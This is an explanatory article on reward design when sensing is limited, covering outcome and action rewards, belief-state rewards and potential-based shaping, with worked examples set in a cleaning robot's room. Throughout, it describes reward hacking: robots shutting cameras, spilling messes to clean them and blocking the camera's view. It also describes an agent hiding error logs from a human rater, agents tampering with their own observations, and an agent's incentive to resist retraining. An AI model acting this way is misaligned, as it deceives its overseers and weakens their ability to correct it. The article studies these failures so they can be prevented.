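# Rewarding actions versus rewarding outcomes when the agent's sensing is limited

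## The problem: a reward can depend only on what is observed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, takes an action, receives a number (the *reward*), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A designer chooses the rule that sets the reward, aiming for some result in the world. An *outcome reward* depends on the result the agent brought about, as far as anyone can measure it. An *action reward* depends on what the agent did at a step, regardless of the result. In chess the outcome is easy to score, because the final position shows who won. In most work outside games, the result can be only partly observed, so the reward has to come from a camera, a counter or somebody's opinion.

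*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show how rewards can go wrong. An outcome reward for seeing no messes relies on a poor measurement, so the robot can earn it by shutting its eyes. An action reward for cleaning up messes is given regardless of where they came from, so the robot can earn it by making new ones to clean. In both cases, the robot gets its reward without giving the designer a clean office. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it.

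Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, described a vacuum cleaner that brings in a load of dirt each morning because its score is the amount of dirt it cleans up. They noted that a designer might choose this score because weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean the floor is. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* generalises from the example that designers should score an agent on what they want in the environment rather than on how they think it should behave. Designers can follow this rule only if they can measure how clean the floor is. If they can't, they fall back on rewarding behaviour, despite the risk the vacuum cleaner illustrates.

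### States, returns and advantages

A *state* s is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands, what lies on the floor and whether its camera is open. After each action a, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an *observation*, which may be noisy or partial. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many different places and require a different action in each. The problem is a *Markov decision process* if the observations always reveal the state, and is *partially observable* otherwise. In the partially observable case, the agent needs a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given all its past actions and observations.

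The agent's *policy* π is the rule by which it chooses, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. (With a hidden state, the policy has to work from the belief or from the history of observations.) The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17. We can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.9 the interaction lasts about ten steps on average. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is *myopic*.

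Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from it under the policy:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The *action value* is the same expectation after a particular first action:

Q(s,a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

The *advantage* is the difference between them, and measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average:

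A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. None of these formulas depends on where the rewards come from. If the rewards leave out a hidden mess, V, Q and A will still be correct for those rewards, but the rewards define the wrong task.

### Whose sensors fall short

A result can be hidden from the agent or from the *overseer*, meaning the person, model or procedure that assigns the rewards. Discussions of hidden results often fail to distinguish these two cases.

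*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) introduces the *monitored Markov decision process*, in which the environment generates a reward at every step, but a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees the reward or only a symbol for "unobservable". Unseen rewards still count towards the return. In one example, a corridor has a small coin at the near end, a large coin at the far end, and a button that gives a negative reward when pushed but makes the coins' rewards visible. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button to learn this. A common exploration method, which assumes that anything untested is excellent, fails here because the agent keeps walking to the near coin and never observes a reward that would correct its estimate.

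The true reward in the corridor is exactly what the designer wants, but the agent lacks the information to learn from it. Sometimes an agent can get that information. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) mentions rewards that become visible when the agent carries a special item or works in an area with instruments, and treats seeking them out as something to plan for. At the other extreme, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a hopeless case in which every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot tell apart from the true one, so no amount of exploring helps.

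When the overseer's sensing is limited, the agent may still see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares pairs of the agent's runs and training fits a reward to the person's choices. In the paper's model, the agent has access to the full state, while the person sees only observations and forms a belief about what happened. Training then favours the policy whose return the person would estimate to be highest. In one example, an agent installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. A person who finds no message in the log cannot tell whether the installation failed silently or the agent never tried it. If the person thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, the agent earns the most reward by hiding errors.

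Lang and colleagues prove a general version for observations that follow deterministically from the state. Compared with a truly optimal policy that does not look optimal to the person, a policy that only looks optimal must raise the person's average overestimate of the result, which they call deceptive inflation, or give up true return while lowering the average underestimate, which they call overjustification, or do both. This would not happen if the person knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, since they would then expect the hidden failures, but nobody overseeing a learning system can do that.

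OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators were judging video clips that gave them little sense of depth. The researchers stopped this particular trick by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. A better sensor on the robot would not have helped, because the problem was the evaluators' view. An overseer can also lack time. Amodei and colleagues contrast how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours with whether any dirt is visible, which is quicker to check and the only one of the two that is practical for every training example.

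*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) puts both limits in one model by giving the human and the AI assistant separate observations. An action *interferes with observations* if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward while leaving the human better informed. For example, covering a lens for one step would qualify if it had no other effect on the world or the immediate reward. The paper proves that even an optimal assistant that shares the human's goals must sometimes interfere, to communicate something only it knows. So a covered lens does not by itself show that the reward is bad. The cleaning robot's reward is bad because the robot is rewarded for the covered lens itself.

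### A room with one mess and one camera

A small example shows how much the true return and the measured return can differ. A robot works in a room with one mess, and it sees only through a camera in the room. At each step the robot can clean, shut the camera, spill a new mess or wait. Each step that ends with the mess present carries a true penalty of 1. Cleaning carries a penalty of 0.2 and shutting the camera a penalty of 0.05, while spilling and waiting carry none. A shut camera stays shut while the robot waits. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

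Cleaning at once and then waiting has a true return of −0.2, because the floor is clean by the end of the first step and there are no penalties afterwards. Shutting the camera and waiting incurs a single penalty of 0.05, plus a penalty of 1 at every step forever. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, its true return is −10.05.

Now suppose the designer can observe only what the camera shows, and subtracts 1 from the reward for each step that ends with a mess *in view*. Cleaning still returns −0.2. Shutting the camera returns −0.05, which is better than cleaning, because no mess is ever in view again.

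Suppose instead that the designer gives a reward of 1 for each mess removed, perhaps by weighing what the robot collects. Cleaning once earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A robot that alternates between cleaning and spilling earns 0.8 at every second step, for a total of 0.8 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.21. Its true return is about −5.79, because there is a mess at the end of every other step.

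| What the robot does | True return | Charge for messes in view | Pay for messes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans once, then waits | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shuts the camera, then waits | −10.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Cleans and spills in turn | −5.79 | −5.79 | 4.21 |
| Waits with the camera open | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The advantages have the same problem. Suppose the robot's current policy is to wait with the camera open, so that V = −10. Under the true reward, cleaning has an advantage of 9.8 and shutting the camera has an advantage of −0.05. Under the penalty for messes in view, cleaning still has an advantage of 9.8, but shutting the camera has an advantage of 9.95. Training on this second pair of advantages pushes the robot towards shutting the camera.

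In this room, the robot and the reward rely on the same camera, so they have the same limits on sensing. Those limits would differ if the robot had a touch sensor. It could then feel the mess with the camera shut, but the penalty for messes in view would not change, so shutting the camera would still return −0.05.

A penalty of more than 0.2 for shutting the camera would make cleaning the better choice again, but a real robot has other options, and each would need its own penalty. Amodei and colleagues mention covering messes with something opaque and hiding from people who might point out new kinds of mess. They also suggest capping the reward, but note that the cap may need to apply to the total rather than to each step. That is the case in the room, where no step earns more than 1, so a cap of 1 per step changes nothing. Rewarding the cleanup of at most one mess in total removes the reason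 to spill, but this works only because the designer knows beforehand that there was one mess, and no cap stops the robot from shutting its camera.

Another of their suggestions is to combine several rewards, but adding the two rewards in the table doesn't solve the problem, even though each ranks the other's exploit below cleaning. If the cost of each action is counted once, cleaning once returns 0.8, and cleaning and spilling in front of the open camera has a negative return. But the robot can combine the two exploits by shutting the camera first and then cleaning and spilling unseen, which returns −0.05 + 0.9 × 4.21, or about 3.74.

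### What a substitute reward has to get right

Both rewards fail because they rank the robot's options incorrectly. The errors in the values themselves matter much less. Rewarding the robot for messes removed gives a single cleaning a return of 0.8 when the true return is −0.2, but this would do no harm if cleaning once still ranked first.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected return J under one but lowers it under the other, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). In the paper's example, a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 to clean. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom misses some differences between policies but never reverses their true order. A reward that counts only the attic does reverse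 it, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. If the comparison includes all policies, even those that choose at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can avoid being hackable only if they order the policies identically or one of them is constant.

If the agent optimizes perfectly, the designer only needs the action with the highest Q under the substitute reward to also have the highest Q under the true reward in every situation. The two rewards can therefore differ in their numbers. Potential functions, for example, assign a number to each state and add changes in that number to the reward. But real training often stops short of the optimum and can jump from one kind of behaviour to another, so Skalse and colleagues insist on the stricter test. A substitute that gets only the top action right guarantees nothing about the policies the agent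 passes through during training or the one it settles on.

A substitute reward has to rank actions in the order of their hidden results, using only what the agent did and what somebody observed. Such a reward always exists in principle. Amodei and colleagues point out that one can construct it using the agent's belief state, but that it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that it is prohibitively hard to use.

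## Rewards computed from beliefs about hidden states

The claim that an equivalent reward always exists rests on a result about planning with poor sensors. Amodei and colleagues take this result from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), in which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought it into artificial intelligence from operations research. Kaelbling and colleagues had in mind a robot finding its way around an office building with a map of the corridors. The robot sometimes overshoots when it moves and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, so it cannot tell where it is from its latest observation alone.

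### Replacing the hidden state with a belief

Kaelbling and colleagues describe the problem with three functions. T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. O(s′,a,o) is the probability of then observing o. R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The agent cannot see s, so it cannot compute R(s,a), but it can keep a belief state b, where b(s) is the probability it assigns to state s. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

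b′(s′) = O(s′,a,o) × Σ b(s) T(s,a,s′) / Pr(o | a,b)

The sum over all the old states s gives the probability of each new state before the observation arrives. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that were likely to produce the observation. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

In one small example, a robot is somewhere in a row of four squares, with a goal on the third. It can recognise the goal square, but the other three look identical. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays put if it hits the end of the row. The robot initially assigns a probability of 1/3 to each ordinary square. It then moves east and does not see the goal. It can be on the second square only if it moved successfully from the first, which has a probability of 1/3 × 0.9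 = 0.3. The probability for the fourth square is also 0.3, and for the first it is about 0.067. Dividing each by their total gives beliefs of 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the fourth square rises to 0.736.

The belief state retains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting the rest. It can treat the belief itself as the state, and this new state is always visible to it. The reward becomes the average of the true reward over the states the agent might be in:

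ρ(b,a) = Σ b(s) R(s,a)

If the belief is correct, ρ and R have the same average at every step under any policy that chooses actions from the agent's own history of actions and observations. Every such policy therefore has the same expected return under both rewards, so ρ passes the strict test that Skalse and colleagues set, which requires the two rewards to rank all the policies in the same order. ρ is still an outcome reward, but the outcome is inferred rather than measured. The agent computes b from its actions and observations, so ρ depends only on those.

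### The belief reward in the room

In the room with one mess and one camera, the belief is a single number, the probability that there is a mess on the floor. The robot has seen the mess, so this probability starts at 1. Cleaning always works, so it lowers the probability to 0, and the robot's return is −0.2, the penalty for cleaning.

Shutting the camera does not move the mess, and the camera then gives a dark frame whether the floor is clean or dirty, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief that the floor is dirty at 1. Shutting the camera returns −10.05, the same as under the true reward, so cleaning has the higher return. Shutting the camera and then cleaning and spilling unseen returned 3.74 when the designer added two flawed rewards together. It now returns −6.26, because each spill takes the belief back to 1.

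The belief reward also makes it worth keeping the camera open. Suppose that cleaning works nine times in ten. After one attempt with the camera shut, the robot's belief that the mess remains is 0.1. With the camera open, the robot has a 10% chance of seeing the mess, which makes the belief 1, and a 90% chance of seeing a clean floor, which makes it 0. The average is 0.1 in both cases, so the robot cannot raise its expected reward for that step by choosing what to see, but it can act better afterwards if it keeps the camera open. It then cleans again only if it needs to, and its expected future penalty is about 0.03. With the camera shut, its best option is to clean once more without knowing whether it needs to, and the expected penalty is about 0.30.

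Kaelbling and colleagues show that this holds in general. The best achievable value is a convex function of the belief, so an uncertain belief never has a higher value than the average of the more certain beliefs it could turn into. Gathering information can still lose more reward than the information adds, but information obtained without losing any reward never hurts an agent that plans well.

### What a correct belief requires

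Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that ρ may look strange, since the agent seems to earn reward "for merely believing" that it is in good states. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and the sensors, so it matches the true probabilities.

If the model is wrong, the robot can again favor shutting the camera over cleaning. Suppose the robot's model gives an unseen mess a 90% chance of vanishing at each step. After the robot shuts the camera, its belief that the mess is still there falls to 0.1, then 0.01, and so on. The expected penalties add up to only 0.11, and the expected return is −0.16, which is better than the −0.2 for cleaning. The true return is −10.05. With the camera open, every frame would have set the belief back to 1, so shutting it also removes the evidence against the model.

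The error in this example has to be large, since the agent would still clean if the chance of vanishing were below about 87%. But the harder the real job, the smaller the error needed to make avoiding it look worthwhile. If the penalty for cleaning were 1 instead of 0.2, a 55% chance of vanishing would be enough.

Even a correct model may be too big to use. An office with 20 rooms, each either clean or dirty, has 2²⁰ states, so a full belief consists of more than a million probabilities. The penalty at step 500 may also depend on a spill at step 3 that no camera has covered since, which is the kind of long-term dependency that Amodei and colleagues had in mind.

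Planning is harder still. A plan for several steps is a tree, with an action at the top and a shorter plan for each possible observation. The room has four actions and three possible observations (a mess, a clean floor and a dark frame). That gives 4 one-step plans, 4 × 4³ = 256 two-step plans and 4 × 256³, or about 67 million, three-step plans. Most of these are never the best choice. Kaelbling and colleagues present an algorithm that avoids listing them all, but its running time can grow exponentially. Exact planning is practical mainly for small problems, such as a tool-selection experiment that uses a Bayesian planner as its standard.

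### Whether the agent would tamper with its belief

A capable agent might also gain by interfering with the belief or the observations behind it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a grid where an agent pushes diamonds into a goal area and earns reward for the diamonds it sees there. The agent can also add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

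One remedy, which follows a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard, computes the reward from the agent's belief instead of its latest observation. The agent saw the real diamonds before it taped anything to the lens, and it can clear the lens later. A model that tracks the real diamonds will therefore predict future observations better than one that doesn't, so training the model to predict gives the agent beliefs about the real diamonds.

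A reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input has to decode them correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If retraining switches the agent from one code to the other, an unchanged reward function will start to reward the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that foresees this may have an incentive to preserve its current model, and so to resist retraining. They can remove the incentive by designing the agent to plan as if its current model would choose all its later actions, assuming that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the agent could seek out beliefs that the reward function decodes incorrectly.

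The belief also has to contain the relevant facts, and it can hold no more information than the history of actions and observations it summarises. It cannot show whether the agent is making progress if nothing in that history does. A reward computed from the full history can therefore capture any task that a belief-based reward can.

Everitt and colleagues take this to its extreme. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designer can give reward only for as long as the agent has followed that policy exactly. In their grid, the agent would earn reward for moving one step up, moving one step right and then stopping. This is a pure action reward, so fake diamonds don't affect it. But they point out that a designer who knew the right steps could simply program the agent to take them. The belief-based reward is more useful because the agent finds the steps itself, though the designer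 has to supply a good model of the world instead.

### When the belief is the overseer's

A person who rates an agent's work also scores what they believe happened, and their belief may rest on much less than the agent can see. Lang and colleagues write G for the true return of a run and B for the person's belief about which run took place. The person's estimate is

G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′ | what the person saw) × G(run′)

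where the sum is over all the runs that might have happened. This has the same form as ρ. The guarantee for ρ does not carry over, because the agent can choose its actions using information that the person lacks, and the person's belief may not allow for this.

The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same with G and G_obs swapped. Lang and colleagues average each error over the runs that a policy produces, and compare the policy with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true return. In deceptive inflation, the average overestimation error and the estimated return are both higher than the reference's. In overjustification, the agent gives up true return, relative to the reference, to lower the average underestimation error.

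Their software-installation example can produce both. An agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The return is 1 for the drivers alone and 11 for the drivers with CUDA. If the CUDA installation fails, the return is −4 if the agent logs the error and, in the version worked here, −5 if it hides the error. The attempt succeeds with probability p. When the log mentions only the drivers, the person assigns probability h to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − h to it having stopped after the drivers. The person therefore estimates the return as (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5), or 1 − 6h.

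| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return (p = 0.5) | Estimate (p = 0.5, h = 0.5) | True return (p = 0.1) | Estimate (p = 0.1, h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With even odds of success and h = 0.5, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them looks better to the person, a case of deceptive inflation. A more suspicious person would prevent this, because logging looks better once h is above 5/6. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated ratings with p = 0.5, varying h and the penalty for hiding errors. The agents switched policies exactly where the theory predicted.

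With a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers. If it did, a person with h = 0.9 would suspect that it had hidden a failure, so training favours overjustification, in which the agent tries CUDA openly even though the attempt will probably fail. Making the person less suspicious does not help. Trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success leaves a much better one. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no value of h leads standard training to the best policy.

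The right value of h depends on what the agent does. If it always tries CUDA and hides its failures, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure, so h should be 1. At p = 0.5, the person would then correctly estimate the return from hiding errors at 3 and prefer logging.

In a later paper that shares two authors with this one, Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes with what they see. (Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, things the person considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time.) Interference makes such a person less certain but does not systematically mislead them. The person can also form calibrated beliefs if they have only a calibrated prior over the assistant's possible policies. If the policy changes between rounds, they need to know the rule by which it changes,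 which is a demanding requirement for someone rating a system in training.

### Recovering the true return from ratings

A designer who knows what the person believes can try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues assume that the person is more likely to choose one run over another the more its estimated return exceeds the other's. With unlimited comparisons, the designer learns all the differences between the estimates, but still has to work back from the estimates to the true returns.

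Lang and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. The operation Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each run, and the operation **B** turns those returns into the person's estimates. If a change to the returns could have come from a change in the rewards, and it averages to zero under the person's belief for every possible observation, it would not alter any of the person's choices. The designer can therefore never rule it out. The set of these changes is the *ambiguity*, written ker **B** ∩ im Γ. The comparisons determine the true return, up to a constant that doesn't affect the best policy, exactly when this set contains only zero.

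The CUDA example fails the condition. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. Suppose the person, on seeing a success, considers these two cases equally likely. The designer could then add 100 to the return for a success with error-hiding and subtract 100 from the return for an ordinary success, and the new returns would fit the ratings just as well. An agent trained on them would hide its errors, even though the designer had modelled the person perfectly.

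In another example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library, which logs no message if it installs successfully. A log that mentions only Python could therefore mean that the agent stopped or that it installed NumPy. The designer can still recover the return of every run in this example. Each return is a sum of rewards for states, so the returns of runs that the person can identify also determine the return for stopping. Combining that with the person's estimate for the ambiguous log gives the return for installing NumPy successfully.

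Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated raters in four settings, two for each example. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, and training that modelled the rater's belief found it in three. The failure was in one of the two CUDA settings. The ratings leave the return ambiguous in both, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the other to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it, though the constant of proportionality depends on the belief and can be large.

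The method needs a probability for every possible run given every possible observation, which nobody could write down for a real rater. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with *features*, higher-level properties of a run that the person cares about. The true return is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The rating is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly the person believes each feature is present. When the robot hand only seemed to grasp an object, a designer who knew what the evaluators believed could have attributed their approval to grasping rather than to blocking the camera's view.

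Suppose a person rates a clip 5 when they believe the robot grasped the object, and 2 when they believe it grasped the object but scratched the table. A scratch must then be worth −3. That is also the return for scratching the table without grasping anything, even if no clip ever led the person to believe that this had happened. But if no clip ever makes them believe the robot scratched the table, we can't infer the value of a scratch from their ratings. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ratings determine the true returns if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features that the person believes in for various observations.

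Lang and Forré show that the designer does not need to know the person's exact features. Another set works if it satisfies the same rule and a linear map translates it into the person's features in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs about each observation. Interpretability researchers have found linear maps from language models' internal representations to features people can understand. Lang and Forré therefore propose building the belief model from a large pretrained model, and leave experiments to future work.

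## Potential-based shaping: extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A belief-based reward needs a good model of the world, or of the person watching it. Designers without such a model often keep whatever outcome reward they can measure and add smaller rewards for progress. They call this *shaping*, a term from animal training. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in the 1930s taught animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simpler steps.

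Rewarding progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

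In the university lecture *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a soccer robot with a similar fault. The designer wants it to score and adds a reward for getting to the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never shoots. The designer could try to make the touching reward small enough to prevent this, but Parr warns that this is hard to get right.

Both agents have found the same exploit as the robot that spills messes in order to clean them up. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a short chain of positions with a goal at the end. Each move earns a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. Moving forward and then back earns (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so an agent that does this for long enough collects more than 100.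 Subtracting 3 for each move back removes the exploit. Moving forward and back then earns a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer chooses any potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds this reward to every move from a state s to a state s′:

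F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are best (sufficiency), and that any added reward that lacks this form changes the best policy in some environment (necessity). Porteus had proved a similar sufficiency result in 1975, according to the notes in *Reward Shaping*.

To prove sufficiency, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

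[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't change this value because it depends only on the starting state.

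The same argument works from any state, so under any policy

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)  and  Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark the values with shaping. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the advantages do not change at all. Shaping also keeps all the policies in the same order, including the mediocre ones, which means that it passes the strict test of Skalse and colleagues.

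The cancellation happens on every run, however the agent chooses its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, use this to extend the guarantee to agents with poor sensors. Their agent crosses a grid while seeing only a small area around itself, but they compute Φ from a full map during training. The map affects how the agent learns but does not change the ranking of its policies, except that a small remainder can affect it when an episode runs out of time.

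The proof also holds whether Φ is computed from the true state, a camera image or a belief. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the potential can even change during training, provided that each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added. Training software can break this condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists replay buffers, which store old experience for reuse, among the components that complicate the guarantee. If a stored reward contains an old potential and the next reward contains a new one, the two potentials no longer cancel.

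### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

In their abstract, Ng and colleagues claim that any change to the reward other than a potential-based one may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, if F does not have the potential form, then there are some transition probabilities and some underlying reward for which every policy that is best with F is suboptimal without it. People often shorten this necessity half of the result to "only potentials are safe", which is too strong.

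We can see why by comparing the paths that lead out of a state. Suppose F pays the same discounted total along every endless path from s, and call this total −Φ(s). It must equal the payment for the first move plus γ times the total from the next state:

−Φ(s) = F(s,a,s′) + γ × (−Φ(s′))

Rearranging gives F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so F has the potential form. If F does not have this form, its totals must differ between two paths from some state, say 5 on the first and 3 on the second. If the underlying reward makes the second path better by 1, an agent that can choose between them should take the second, but adding F makes the first path better by 1.

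Ng and colleagues assumed that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, so any state might lead to any other. In practice, a designer usually knows something, such as that a robot cannot jump across the room. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that, even with some kinds of partial knowledge, potential-based bonuses are still the only ones guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. This holds if, wherever one state could lead to either of two others, the environment might let the agent choose between them by giving it a separate action for each. For example, a designer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where the walls are, can still safely add only potential-based bonuses.

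Jenner and colleagues also give a quick test for unsafe bonuses, which compares the total bonus along two-step paths with the same start and end. A bonus for passing a charging station fails this test because the agent gets more reward on a route past the station than on an equally long route around it.

A designer who knows the environment and the true reward exactly isn't limited to potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task, and potentials are only some of them. In the room with one mess and one camera, for example, we could add a bonus of 1 to the true reward for each mess removed. Spilling a mess lowers the reward by 1 immediately, and cleaning it up a step later adds only 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, so the robot would have no reason to spill.

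But this bonus is safe only with these numbers. A bonus of 1.4 would earn 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 for each mess spilled, which would make spilling profitable. The original bonus would also make spilling profitable if the penalty for a step with a mess were 0.5 instead of 1. With a potential, the designer doesn't need to know any of these numbers.

### A potential in the room

Let Φ be −1 when the floor has a mess and 0 when it is clean. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 1 for removing the mess and −0.9 for spilling on a clean floor. Keeping a clean floor clean earns 0, and leaving a mess earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1.

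The robot starts with a mess, so Φ(s₀) = −1 and every policy collects a total of 1. If it cleans once, it gets the 1 immediately. If it waits forever, it gets 0.1 at every step, which comes to 0.1 × 10 = 1 after discounting. If it cleans and spills in turn, it gets 1 − 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.656 + 0.656 − …, which also comes to 1. This loop collected 4.21 when the designer rewarded each mess removed, but now it collects no more than cleaning once.

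Since every policy collects the same amount, shaping adds 1 to every return:

| What the robot does | Shaping and action costs only | True reward plus shaping | Charge for messes in view plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans once, then waits | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shuts the camera, then waits | 0.95 | −9.05 | 0.95 |
| Cleans and spills in turn | −0.05 | −4.79 | −4.79 |
| Waits with the camera open | 1.00 | −9.00 | −9.00 |

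Cleaning is still the best policy when shaping is added to the true reward, but shutting the camera still beats cleaning, 0.95 to 0.80, when shaping is added to the penalty for messes in view. Shaping alone gives the robot no reason to clean, and if its actions carry a penalty, the best policy is to do nothing. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the reward it is added to, so if that reward ignores hidden messes, the agent will still ignore them.

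This potential also assumes that someone knows whether there is a mess when the camera is shut. A designer who knew this could penalize the mess directly. If the designer has only the camera, Φ has to be −1 for a mess *in view*. The robot then receives the reward of 1 as soon as it shuts the camera, and would lose 0.9 by opening it again on the mess. The theorem still holds, since the total is still 1 for every policy, but the shaping reward now encourages the robot to shut the camera as much as to clean up the mess.

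Some designers leave γ out of the formula and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the extra reward. This equals the proper shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which in the room is a penalty of 0.1 for every step that ends with a mess. Waiting forever then yields 0 instead of 1, and shaping does favour cleaning, because the potential now acts as an outcome reward. But an outcome reward is only as reliable as the sensor used to compute it. With Φ computed from the camera image, shutting the camera still scores higher than cleaning, 0.95 to 0.80.

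In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues deliberately left γ out when they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They found that training was faster and much more stable without it, and accepted losing the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

### What happens when an episode ends

The proof that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged assumes that the run continues until γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes. Most training uses episodes that end, so this term remains. It depends on where the agent finishes, so it can change the best policy.

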